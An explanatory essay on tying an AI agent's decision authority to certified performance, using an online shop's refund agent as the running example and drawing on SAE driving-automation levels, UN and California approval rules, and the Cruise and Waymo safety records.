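# Conditioning Delegation of Decisions to AI Agents on Certified Performance

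## What it means to tie an agent's authority to certified performance

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending a message or making a payment. An organization that uses one must decide how much decision authority to give it, meaning permission to put decisions into effect, with or without a person's approval. The organization can grant this authority in stages, starting with little and adding more only after tests, which someone vouches for, show that the agent performs well enough on a stated kind of work. The makers and regulators of road vehicles have taken this method furthest, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

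A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop first runs the agent on several hundred old requests and compares its recommendations with what experienced staff decided at the time. When the agent starts on new requests, it reads the customer's message, the order record and the shop's refund policy, then drafts a recommendation and a reply, but at this stage an employee makes the decision.

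Later, the agent prepares a payment and sends the money only if an employee approves. The test for this step has to check whether the agent pays the right customer the right amount exactly once, even when the payment system stalls halfway, because drafting never tested this.

After that, the agent issues refunds of up to $50 on its own and still asks for approval above that limit. Nobody checks the smaller refunds before the money is sent, so the shop needs to know how often the agent's own proposals for them were wrong before employees corrected them. It also needs to know what the agent does with messages that someone else should handle, such as a complaint that the product caused an injury. A clean record from the approval stage does not settle either question, because employees may have corrected the agent's mistakes.

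### The rule

One sentence covers all three steps: this agent may take these actions, at this level, in this domain, while this evidence holds.

"This agent" means the model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software, so a new model under the same product name counts as a different agent. "These actions" might be refunds to the original payment card, but not gift vouchers or changes of address. The level of authority is a grade that sets what the agent does itself, what a person does, and who takes over when the agent cannot continue. The domain might be domestic orders of physical goods, within 30 days of delivery, with correspondence in English. The last clause limits how long the permission lasts. If the shop rewrites its refund policy, the old test results no longer apply, and the authority based on them lapses until someone tests the agent again.

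Proposals for business agents use nearly the same formula. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls it a "bounded claim" that the agent is reliable at one autonomy tier, in one domain, for listed classes of action and under a given set of controls, "and nothing else". The claim should specify the controls because they affect how safe the agent is. A refund agent is safer behind a payment system that blocks a second refund on the same order than it is without that block, so a test of one arrangement is poor evidence about the other.

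*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the idea as an "operational envelope". A run of the agent complies with its envelope only if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the permitted domain, keeps the conditions that must always hold and obeys the applicable regulations. A run that breaks any of these rules at any step is non-compliant, even if its outcome is good. The paper also requires testing to grow stricter with authority, so an agent must face more test scenarios and reach a higher pass mark at level *j* than at any lower level *i*. The paper presents this as a design requirement, without deriving it from a more basic principle, and leaves the numbers to engineers. The refund example suggests why the requirement is reasonable, since each increase in authority removes a person who used to absorb mistakes.

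### Two simpler rules

A leading model's success on much harder problems does not show that it can manage the shop's refunds. Giving it authority on that basis would confuse capability with autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement, and capability as how well it performs on evaluation benchmarks. It reports that most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks. Because a benchmark score comes from other tasks and tools, it doesn't measure how the model will handle this refund policy, this payment software or the customers who will try to cheat both. The score also provides no basis for authorizing refunds of $50 but not $5,000. Capability is still a good reason to test a model, and benchmark scores are an easy way to rule out weak ones.

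At the other extreme, the shop could permanently require an employee to approve every refund. This keeps a named person responsible for each payment, and it may well be the right long-term arrangement for rare or grave decisions. But with thousands of small refunds, employees spend time on even the routine cases, and customers have to wait for approval. Employees may also stop checking carefully after accepting several hundred correct proposals in a row. Staged delegation uses the approval period as a source of evidence as well as a safeguard. If employees really read the proposals, their acceptances and corrections show which refunds the agent can handle without them.

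### Levels of driving automation

Graded scales of automation are older than driverless cars. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-step scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. It runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and reporting to the person only if it decides to. At one of the middle steps, the computer acts if the person approves.

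The best-known scale today is J3016, which the engineers' association SAE first issued in 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition produced jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, set much of the current vocabulary. It sorts driving features into six levels, based mostly on who performs the driving task and who serves as the fallback. The driving task means steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events on it. It excludes choosing the destination, which people still do even at Level 5, much as the shop still writes its own refund policy whatever the agent may do alone.

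| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who is the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver, while the system handles either steering or speed | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and responds | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
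| 4, high | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | Unlimited |

A person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may steer itself for an hour, but the person behind the wheel is still driving, because the feature does not recognize every hazard and may give no warning. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, gave General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot as examples of Level 2 in a 2021 interview with Brooke and Visnic, editors at SAE's magazine division. The same interview describes people failing to keep to this role. Tesla checked for a driver's hands with a sensor in the steering wheel, but a counterweight hung on the wheel could fool it, and some users left the driver's seat.

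Levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback, the person or system that takes over when the automation fails or leaves its domain. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, so a system may be able to drive but unable to cope with its own breakdown. A Level 3 system that meets a crash scene it cannot handle asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 system has to manage without anyone, so if a computing module fails, it might switch on the hazard lights, steer to the shoulder, park and call for help.

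That parked car is in a safe state, a condition that the system can reach on its own and in which the risk is acceptably low. The vehicle standard's term is "minimal risk condition", defined as a stable, stopped condition. Some Level 3 cars can reach one in favorable circumstances, such as when the road has a free shoulder. They are still Level 3 because they would need the person on a bridge without a shoulder.

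For the refund agent, a safe state could be a request that stays open in an employee's queue, with no money sent and a note of what the agent has already done. The note matters most when the agent stops halfway, for example after canceling the order but before refunding the customer. The fallback is the employee who works through the queue. If the shop has nobody on duty at weekends, the agent has no fallback from Friday evening, even though it still has a safe state.

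People can help a Level 4 system without becoming its fallback. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is Level 4 if someone in a control room sends it instructions and it carries out the maneuver itself, but Level 3 if that person steers it remotely. The same distinction could apply at a refund desk, between an employee who takes over a case and one who confirms that a photograph shows a broken hinge and leaves the decision to the agent.

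SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced the 2021 edition in September 2026. It keeps levels 0 to 5 and still sorts by roles, but rewords the levels' short descriptions. Level 4, for example, is now automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions. A contract or rule that borrows a definition should name the edition it comes from.

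### Why a level needs a domain

Levels 4 and 5 have the same answers to the two questions but differ in their operational design domain, or ODD. In the 2021 edition, SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a manufacturer specifically designed a system or feature, including "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the vehicle is outside its domain on the base after dark.

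A level of automation can badly mislead when it is given without a domain. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far better technology, despite its lower level. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis as the everyday example of Level 4, which puts them at the same level as the shuttles. SAE International therefore describes a feature by its level and domain together, a pair it calls a "usage specification". Saying that a refund agent "acts alone" is just as uninformative unless the shop adds whether it means for lost parcels under $10 or for every complaint.

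Limiting a system to a domain is also of little use if the system cannot tell when it has left. Under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features must monitor their own limits and prevent operation beyond them, while at Levels 1 and 2 the driver may do this. A Level 3 or 4 highway feature that needs visible lane lines may keep operating over a short faded stretch by following the car ahead, but must request help if the lines stay faint. An agent that pays refunds on its own must likewise detect requests outside its domain and not act on them, since no employee will see them.

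Domains are still hard to write, even though people agree on the definition. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people at automotive suppliers, carmakers, a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. All 13 accepted SAE's definition and said that the industry had no standard format for an ODD. They also worked in different orders. One started from the intended use and derived the domain from it, while another started from a provisional domain and cut the list of uses to fit. Heyn and colleagues add that a level of safety holds only in a domain that engineers have both specified and tested. A manufacturer might design for rain but test only in sunshine, and only the tested part of the domain can support a grant of authority.

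### Classifying and certifying

An SAE level is a classification that the manufacturer assigns to a feature based on what it designed the feature to do, and the feature doesn't have to pass a test. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a level, and that the standard "imposes no requirements". Carmakers met the same difficulty in a joint project of six companies, which Tellis summarized for Ford in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. The project could assign any feature a level with five yes-or-no questions, but it produced only preliminary test methods, and only for Level 2, having found the possibilities at Level 3 and above "virtually unlimited".

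SAE's driving automation levels record design intent, so poor performance does not change them. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle stays at Level 5, and a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still designated as its fallback. The levels also do not rank quality, and SAE rejects fractional levels such as 2.5. These rules suit a vocabulary but would be a serious defect in a system of permissions, where an agent ought to lose some of its authority after a month of poor performance.

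One of SAE's examples distinguishes a system's design level from its permission. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains a Level 4 design while a test driver sits in it, ready to intervene, even though it is currently permitted to drive only under supervision. Similarly, the refund agent can have everything it needs to pay customers alone but have authority only to draft.

Closing that gap requires two other documents, a safety case and a certificate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In its safety case, the shop might argue that wrong refunds under $50 are rare, that the payment system caps the daily total, and that requests outside the domain reliably reach an employee, with test results supporting each claim. A certificate is a signed statement that a given deployment met stated requirements in a stated domain. It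 also lists its evidence, expiry date and limits.

Approval is a separate step, taken by whoever can grant the authority. For vehicles, approval is a matter of law, with rules separate from the SAE levels. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved only in June 2026. In the shop, the manager sets the agent's payment limit. Even if the agent has a sound certificate for refunds up to $50, she can set the limit at zero until someone is on duty at weekends to work through the queue.

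## How driverless vehicles are approved, one set of conditions at a time

A company that wants to run driverless vehicles on public roads seeks permission for a particular vehicle under particular conditions, called its domain. The company describes the domain, builds a safety case, and tests the vehicle in simulation, on a closed track and on the road. If an authority approves the vehicle, the company reports incidents for as long as it runs the vehicle. It can apply for a wider domain later, and the authority can narrow the domain or withdraw approval. Countries disagree about how much of this an outsider should check before the vehicle reaches the road.

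### Prior approval and self-certification

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a carmaker cannot sell a new model until a government authority has approved it. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN vehicle regulation recognize each other's approvals. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) gives this as a main benefit, since a manufacturer can build to one set of rules for many markets. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, investigates defects and enforces recalls afterwards.

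Self-certification works fairly well for brakes or seat belts, because the federal standards describe tests that NHTSA can repeat on a car it has bought. No federal standard describes such a test for how well a car drives itself. The maker of a driverless car therefore decides what counts as safe enough, and a crash may be the first sign that it decided wrongly. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organization, raised this problem in comments to NHTSA and asked that the agency or outside experts independently assess safety cases, so that they would not become "unreviewed self-attestations".

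Prior approval is slower, and an authority without specialists may do little more than check that the documents are complete. But the argument does go to someone who gains nothing from an early launch.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two rules for driverless vehicles. One is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement, for countries that require prior approval. The other is a parallel global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory then starts its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation into national law, or tells the forum in writing why it cannot. The United States supported the new text, but this did not change American law, and manufacturers there still certify their own vehicles.

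The UN regulation cannot enter into force before about January 30, 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than one-fifth of the parties disagree. Early reports gave the wrong date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month. The regulation's number, 185, is in square brackets in the notice because it is still provisional.

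### From the domain to the safety case

The UN regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the register at GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The manufacturer proposes the domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle will drive itself, such as motorways for a truck or city streets for a taxi. Everything the manufacturer must then prove relates to those conditions. Within its domain, the vehicle must obey traffic rules, react properly to other road users and avoid disrupting traffic. It must also handle reaching the limits of its domain, if necessary by bringing itself to a safe state.

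The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for looking for hazards, deciding who must fix them and checking that the fixes worked. Auditors examine these procedures as well as the vehicle, because the software will keep changing after approval and no authority can re-examine every release. The audit gives the authority some reason to trust the releases it doesn't examine.

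The safety case then applies to one driving system in its domain. For a city taxi, one claim might be that the car stops in time for pedestrians at night at up to 30 miles per hour. The manufacturer could support this with thousands of simulated crossings, a few dozen track tests with dummies, and records from night driving. Another claim would cover heavy rain, which reduces camera visibility. The manufacturer would have to show that the car detects the rain and parks before visibility becomes too poor. The draft rules called for such arguments about ordinary traffic, critical situations such as an imminent collision, and failures of the system itself.

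Simulation, track and road tests make up for one another's weaknesses. A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene with a thousand small variations, but its results depend on how well it imitates real sensors and people. Track tests use real brakes and real wet asphalt, but engineers can stage only a few scenes a day. Road tests reveal events nobody thought to simulate, but dangerous ones are rare. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists all three as parts of the validation that the global technical regulation requires.

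The UN rules also set credibility requirements for test environments. A manufacturer that relies on a simulator has to show that the simulator's results can be trusted, for example by running the same emergency stop on a track and in the simulator and comparing the stopping distances. Without such a check, a fault in the simulator could make every simulated result too favorable, and running more simulations would not reveal the fault.

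The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to the summary in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft's wording was "competent and careful". This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is also hard to measure, since no database records the crashes of competent and careful drivers separately. Consumer Reports accepted the comparison as a general idea but said it was insufficient without objective criteria for judging whether a vehicle meets it.

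### Why the rules contain few pass marks

A laboratory can test a seat belt by pulling on it with a set force, but there is no comparable test for driving. In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reproduces the record of that session.

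One reason for this choice is that the combinations of road, weather and behavior are too many to list, as the carmakers' joint project found when it tried to write tests for Level 3 and above. Manufacturers would also be tempted to tune their software to the items on any short published list. And a list that suited a motorway truck would leave out most of what a city taxi meets, such as children running out between parked cars.

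However, much depends on the judgment of whoever reads the safety case, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The drafting group is writing a guidance and interpretation document to reduce such differences. China told the working party that its own national regulation would build on the global text with more detailed provisions.

Even basic terms can be hard to agree on. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some other experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter. The draft already described the behavior of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so the dispute was more about the definition than about whether a car should brake for a deer.

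In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology". That caution seems right, because a safety case is only as good as its reviewer, and the system is too new for anyone to know how often reviewers will reject one.

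Reporting after approval compensates for some of this uncertainty. The draft required prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on other serious events and periodic reports on broader trends. Consumer Reports wanted any American version to require crash reports to state whether the vehicle had left its domain, whether a relevant system had failed, whether the vehicle had requested help or tried to reach a safe state, and whether a remote worker was involved. It also wanted the total miles driven, because ten crashes in a million miles is a much higher rate than ten in a hundred million.

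### Automated lane keeping, from 60 to 130 km/h

An older UN rule shows how a domain can grow. In June 2020 the same forum adopted Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which covers Level 3 systems that drive within a motorway lane while a person stays ready to take over. The first version allowed these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It also capped their speed at 60 km/h (37 mph), which in practice confined them to traffic jams.

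These limits removed many of the hardest problems. The car would meet no oncoming traffic and, barring accidents, no pedestrians. At low speed it could stop within a short distance. In June 2022 the forum adopted an amendment, effective January 2023, that raised the speed limit to 130 km/h (81 mph) and permitted automatic lane changes.

Driving at 130 km/h is a different task from driving at 60, even on the same road. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the faster car needs about 4.7 times as far to brake. Its sensors must recognize an obstacle from much farther away, and it covers more than twice as much road while a person gets ready to take over. A flawless record in traffic jams would be weak evidence that a car can meet these demands.

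The higher limit also did not authorize any existing car to go faster. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation from the German authority in December 2021, for up to 60 km/h. It obtained approval for 95 km/h (59 mph) only in December 2024, almost two years after the rule began to allow 130. The forum had let manufacturers apply for higher speeds, but each still had to produce evidence for the speed it wanted.

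### California's three permits

California is an exception in the American system because companies need the state's permission to operate driverless vehicles there. The first testing rules, which required a driver behind the wheel, date from September 2014, according to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. Rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised the whole set in April 2026. Under the revised rules, a company that plans a driverless service must obtain three permits in order.

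| Permit | Person at the wheel | Road testing needed first, for light vehicles | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | None, but tests under controlled conditions | Two years |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles with a test driver | Two years |
| Deployment of a driverless vehicle | Nobody | 50,000 miles without a driver | No fixed end |

Heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles in each of the two testing stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). During testing, a company may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

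The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to test a vehicle under controlled conditions that imitate each intended domain as closely as practicable before driving it on public roads. Under the article, a safety case must cover functional safety (malfunctions such as a dead sensor) and the safety of the intended function (harm from a system that works as designed, such as a camera blinded by low sun). It must also cover the safety of the AI components, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case.

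For deployment, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires documents from the manufacturer, nearly all of them about the vehicles' operational design domain. The manufacturer must certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside that domain. It must also list the weather and road conditions they cannot handle, describe what they do when they encounter those conditions, and give each local authority a list of the public roads, days and hours of operation. Company representatives sign the plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV approves an application if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

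The required mileage provides only modest evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it runs its robotaxis have nearly four injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an ordinary driver would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about five times in six. Testing over that distance can expose a bad system, but a clean record is not enough to show that a system is good, so approval has to depend mostly on the safety case.

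To widen its domain, a manufacturer applies again with an updated safety case and, for light vehicles, at least 25,000 more test miles throughout the new domain. Changes that the DMV must approve before they take effect include a new geographic area, a new type of road, different operating hours, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one, and driving in conditions that the manufacturer had earlier declared too difficult, such as fog.

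That list does not include new software. The manufacturer promises to keep the system up to date and to validate its updates, but a new version that stays within the approved conditions does not by itself require an application. This may be tolerable for vehicles, since weekly applications would overwhelm the DMV and delay safety fixes. An authority that copied the list for AI agents would have to add new software, since a new model counts as a different agent.

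Once deployed, the vehicles generate ongoing reports on collisions, system failures, hard braking and cars stranded in traffic. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to issue notices citing driverless cars. The manufacturer has 72 hours to answer a notice, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

### How Cruise lost its permits

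In August 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won permission from California's utilities commission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. About a week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV opened an investigation and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime, and the company agreed.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard way to reach a safe state, and it would have been sensible after a side impact. It caused harm here because the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact.

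On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It judged the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the car began to pull over. Cruise disputed this account. The company kept its permit for testing with a driver, the lowest permit level. It soon stopped driverless operation nationwide, and General Motors ended the robotaxi program in December 2024.

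The accusation about the video mattered as much as the crash, because an authority that depends on a company's own records cannot keep an approval in force once it doubts those records. The current California DMV rules still allow immediate suspension for misrepresenting the safety of the system or for an imminent hazard.

The 2026 rules also turn the informal request of August 2023 into a formal power. The DMV can now reduce the fleet, remove an area or type of road, shorten the hours, exclude some weather or require a person in the vehicle again. It lifts the restriction when the manufacturer provides data showing that the problem is gone. These partial measures make it easier to act early, because officials who can only withdraw permission entirely may wait too long to do so.

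### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest published record of any driverless fleet in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo itself publishes the comparison between its cars and human drivers.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
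|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as bars on a chart. The ranges in the last column are instead calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, treating the human benchmark as exact. The range is widest for serious crashes because there were only about 3, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

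The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo's analysts adjust it for the parts of each city where the cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%.

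The benefit varies by place and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers have a much higher injury crash rate in San Francisco. The reduction was 96% for intersection crashes and 48% for front-to-rear crashes.

Waymo has a commercial interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. Waymo offers the underlying data for download, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, in papers written largely by its own researchers. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires of every operator under a federal order, so the evidence depends partly on that order. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has sought to renew it for three years in a reduced form.

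These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the human drivers around them. They do not show whether the cars match a competent and careful driver, because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has a model of an attentive, sober driver for its simulations, but nobody knows how many real miles such people drive, so the company cannot calculate a crash rate for them.

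The crash record also covers only some driving conditions. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports a similar objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The miles come from many software versions, so the average may not describe the latest one. Waymo decides whether a version is safe enough before releasing it, in its safety case, and uses the crash data as a later check.

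Recalls have revealed weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because it was being towed at an odd angle and the software mispredicted its path. Waymo recalled the software in early 2024. In May 2025 it announced a recall of 1,212 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It issued another recall in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The Austin school district reported that this continued after Waymo updated the software.

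School buses and gates are ordinary features of the streets where Waymo had permission to drive. The domain described the area correctly, but the tests had not covered everything in it well enough. The school bus violations caused no reported injuries, so a regulator who watched only the injury rate would have missed a fault that could kill a child.

Crash rates also don't count cars that stop and block traffic. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered hundreds of dark traffic signals. The software could treat each one as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation first. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. Each request was reasonable, but nobody had staffed the remote team to handle requests from a whole fleet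 at once.

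## How open-ended tasks differ from driving

Every fault in Waymo's record occurred in one kind of work, driving on public roads. The online shop could give its agent a similarly narrow job, such as paying refunds of up to $50 under a written policy. It could also tell the same agent to "look after our customers" as a standing instruction. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a study of agents that choose their own tasks, defines an open-ended environment as one without a fixed end state, time horizon or final objective. Looking after customers fits that definition because the work never ends and nobody has said what would count as success.

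The vehicle procedure can work for the refunds with a few changes, but most of its steps fail on the broader job for several separate reasons.

### One task or thousands

A driverless car's task stays the same even as traffic varies, whereas AI agents are given many different tasks. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents by February 2026. Two-thirds were for software work, but others could search for concert tickets, grade students or trade on financial markets. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* presents a preliminary list of 52 possible uses in finance alone.

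This variety makes the domain harder to describe and tests harder to plan. A manufacturer can write one description for a city taxi and base all its tests on it. The shop would need a separate description for each task, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. An agent that pays refunds correctly may still be bad at negotiating with a courier. Some banks have platforms where employees build their own agents, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* rejects a single reliability claim for a whole platform as "too broad to bind anything".

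The breadth of an agent's tasks is separate from their difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on several scales, including goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity rises as an agent has to break a goal into parts and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of different tasks that an agent can do well. A Waymo car gets 4 for goal complexity because it has to weigh safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, also gets 4 when it has tools, but it gets 3 for generality while the car gets 2.

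These ratings are the judgment of two researchers, and newer models would probably score higher. Still, they suggest that a complex goal does not by itself prevent certification, since authorities already approve cars that pursue one. The highest level of goal complexity is more of a problem because it includes the ability to "interpret underspecified objectives". An agent told to "look after our customers" would need this ability, since it would have to decide what customers need before deciding how to provide it.

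Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales describe agents, but the shop has one agent and two possible jobs, so it should ask how much generality and goal complexity each job requires. The refund job perhaps requires level 2 on both scales, however capable the agent is.

### Limits that depend on meaning

A car can measure its speed, find its position on a map and detect heavy rain. Software can check some of the refund agent's limits just as easily, including the amount, the delivery date and the payment card. But the shop also wants a person to handle any complaint that a product caused an injury, and a customer might write only that "my son came out in spots, so I'd like my money back". If the agent doesn't recognize this as an injury complaint, it has left its domain without detecting it.

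Limits of this kind make boundary detection harder. For refunds, the shop can reduce the problem by collecting examples of injury complaints and testing whether the agent hands them over. For the broader job of looking after customers, it is unclear what the agent should detect. That job might include warning customers about a competitor's faulty product, or giving someone who has lost their job more time to pay. Two sensible managers could disagree about either case, so no test could specify the right answer.

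Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, extend the idea of a vehicle's domain to cover such limits. Their domain includes physical conditions, sensor conditions and circumstances such as the time of day, as well as authorization rules and social conditions such as privacy. For example, a care-home robot may be physically able to enter Room 15 but must stay out during a clinical procedure. They want software to decide, yes or no, whether the robot is inside its domain. That is realistic when someone has recorded the procedure in a schedule, but much harder when the robot has to infer it from a closed door and a lowered voice.

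### Counting decisions and learning how they turned out

Injuries per million miles is a useful measure because one mile is roughly comparable with another. Decisions have no such natural unit. Refund requests come close to being comparable, since each one leads to a payment or a refusal and the limit keeps every loss small. Under the broader instruction, one decision might be how to answer a thank-you note and another whether to change the courier for 20,000 orders. A 1% error rate across both kinds would be almost no help in estimating the likely damage.

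The choice of unit can also distort the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. Anthropic warns that this sample overrepresents work with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. If the shop measured errors per tool call, the agent's record would improve whenever it took more steps to do the same work. This makes the measurement stage of the vehicle procedure less reliable, including any comparison with human performance.

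Most crashes are obvious at once, while a bad decision may surface months later or never. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses will probably complain the same day, but one who receives $40 by mistake probably won't report it. A shop that relies on complaints will therefore see nearly all the wrongful refusals and few of the wrongful payments, so an agent that pays everyone will look excellent. If wrongful payments typically take two months to show up in the accounts, a review after one month will find very few of them.

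The shop can fix this for refunds by having an employee recheck a random sample of payments each week, but it has no comparable fix for the broader job. A customer who leaves after a year may have moved, found a lower price or resented a message that the agent sent in March. A long delay between an action and its result weakens the kind of reporting that vehicle authorities rely on after approval, and that reporting matters most where the tests before approval were weak.

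### Stopping halfway

A car in difficulty can usually pull over, and most of the time a parked car harms nobody. But pulling over isn't always safe, as the Cruise accident showed, and a stop that is safe for one car may be dangerous for a fleet. After the San Francisco blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake or fire.

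An agent that has canceled an order but not yet refunded it is in a worse position than a vehicle that can stop safely. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which adapts the SAE levels to business software, replaces the vehicle's safe stop with rollback, a return to an earlier stable state. Rollback works on a database record but not on an email that the customer has read.

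For refunds, the shop can put all the reversible steps first and the payment last. The agent can then stop safely at any time except during the payment. If the payment system stalls then, the agent must find out whether the money was sent before trying again.

The broader job allows no such arrangement. Suppose the agent has promised replacements to 300 customers and then learns that the supplier wants payment in advance, which the agent isn't authorized to make. Stopping would break the promises, and paying would exceed its authority. Handing the problem to an employee helps only if that employee can quickly learn what the agent promised and to whom. Tasks like this weaken the fallback that Level 4 automation depends on.

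### Changing tools and hostile messages

An agent can gain a new ability overnight, whereas a car's steering and brakes stay the same from week to week. Stein estimated from download figures that tools that change something, rather than read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. AI is also speeding up the production of tools. Developers used AI help to build 6% of new tool servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents, in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

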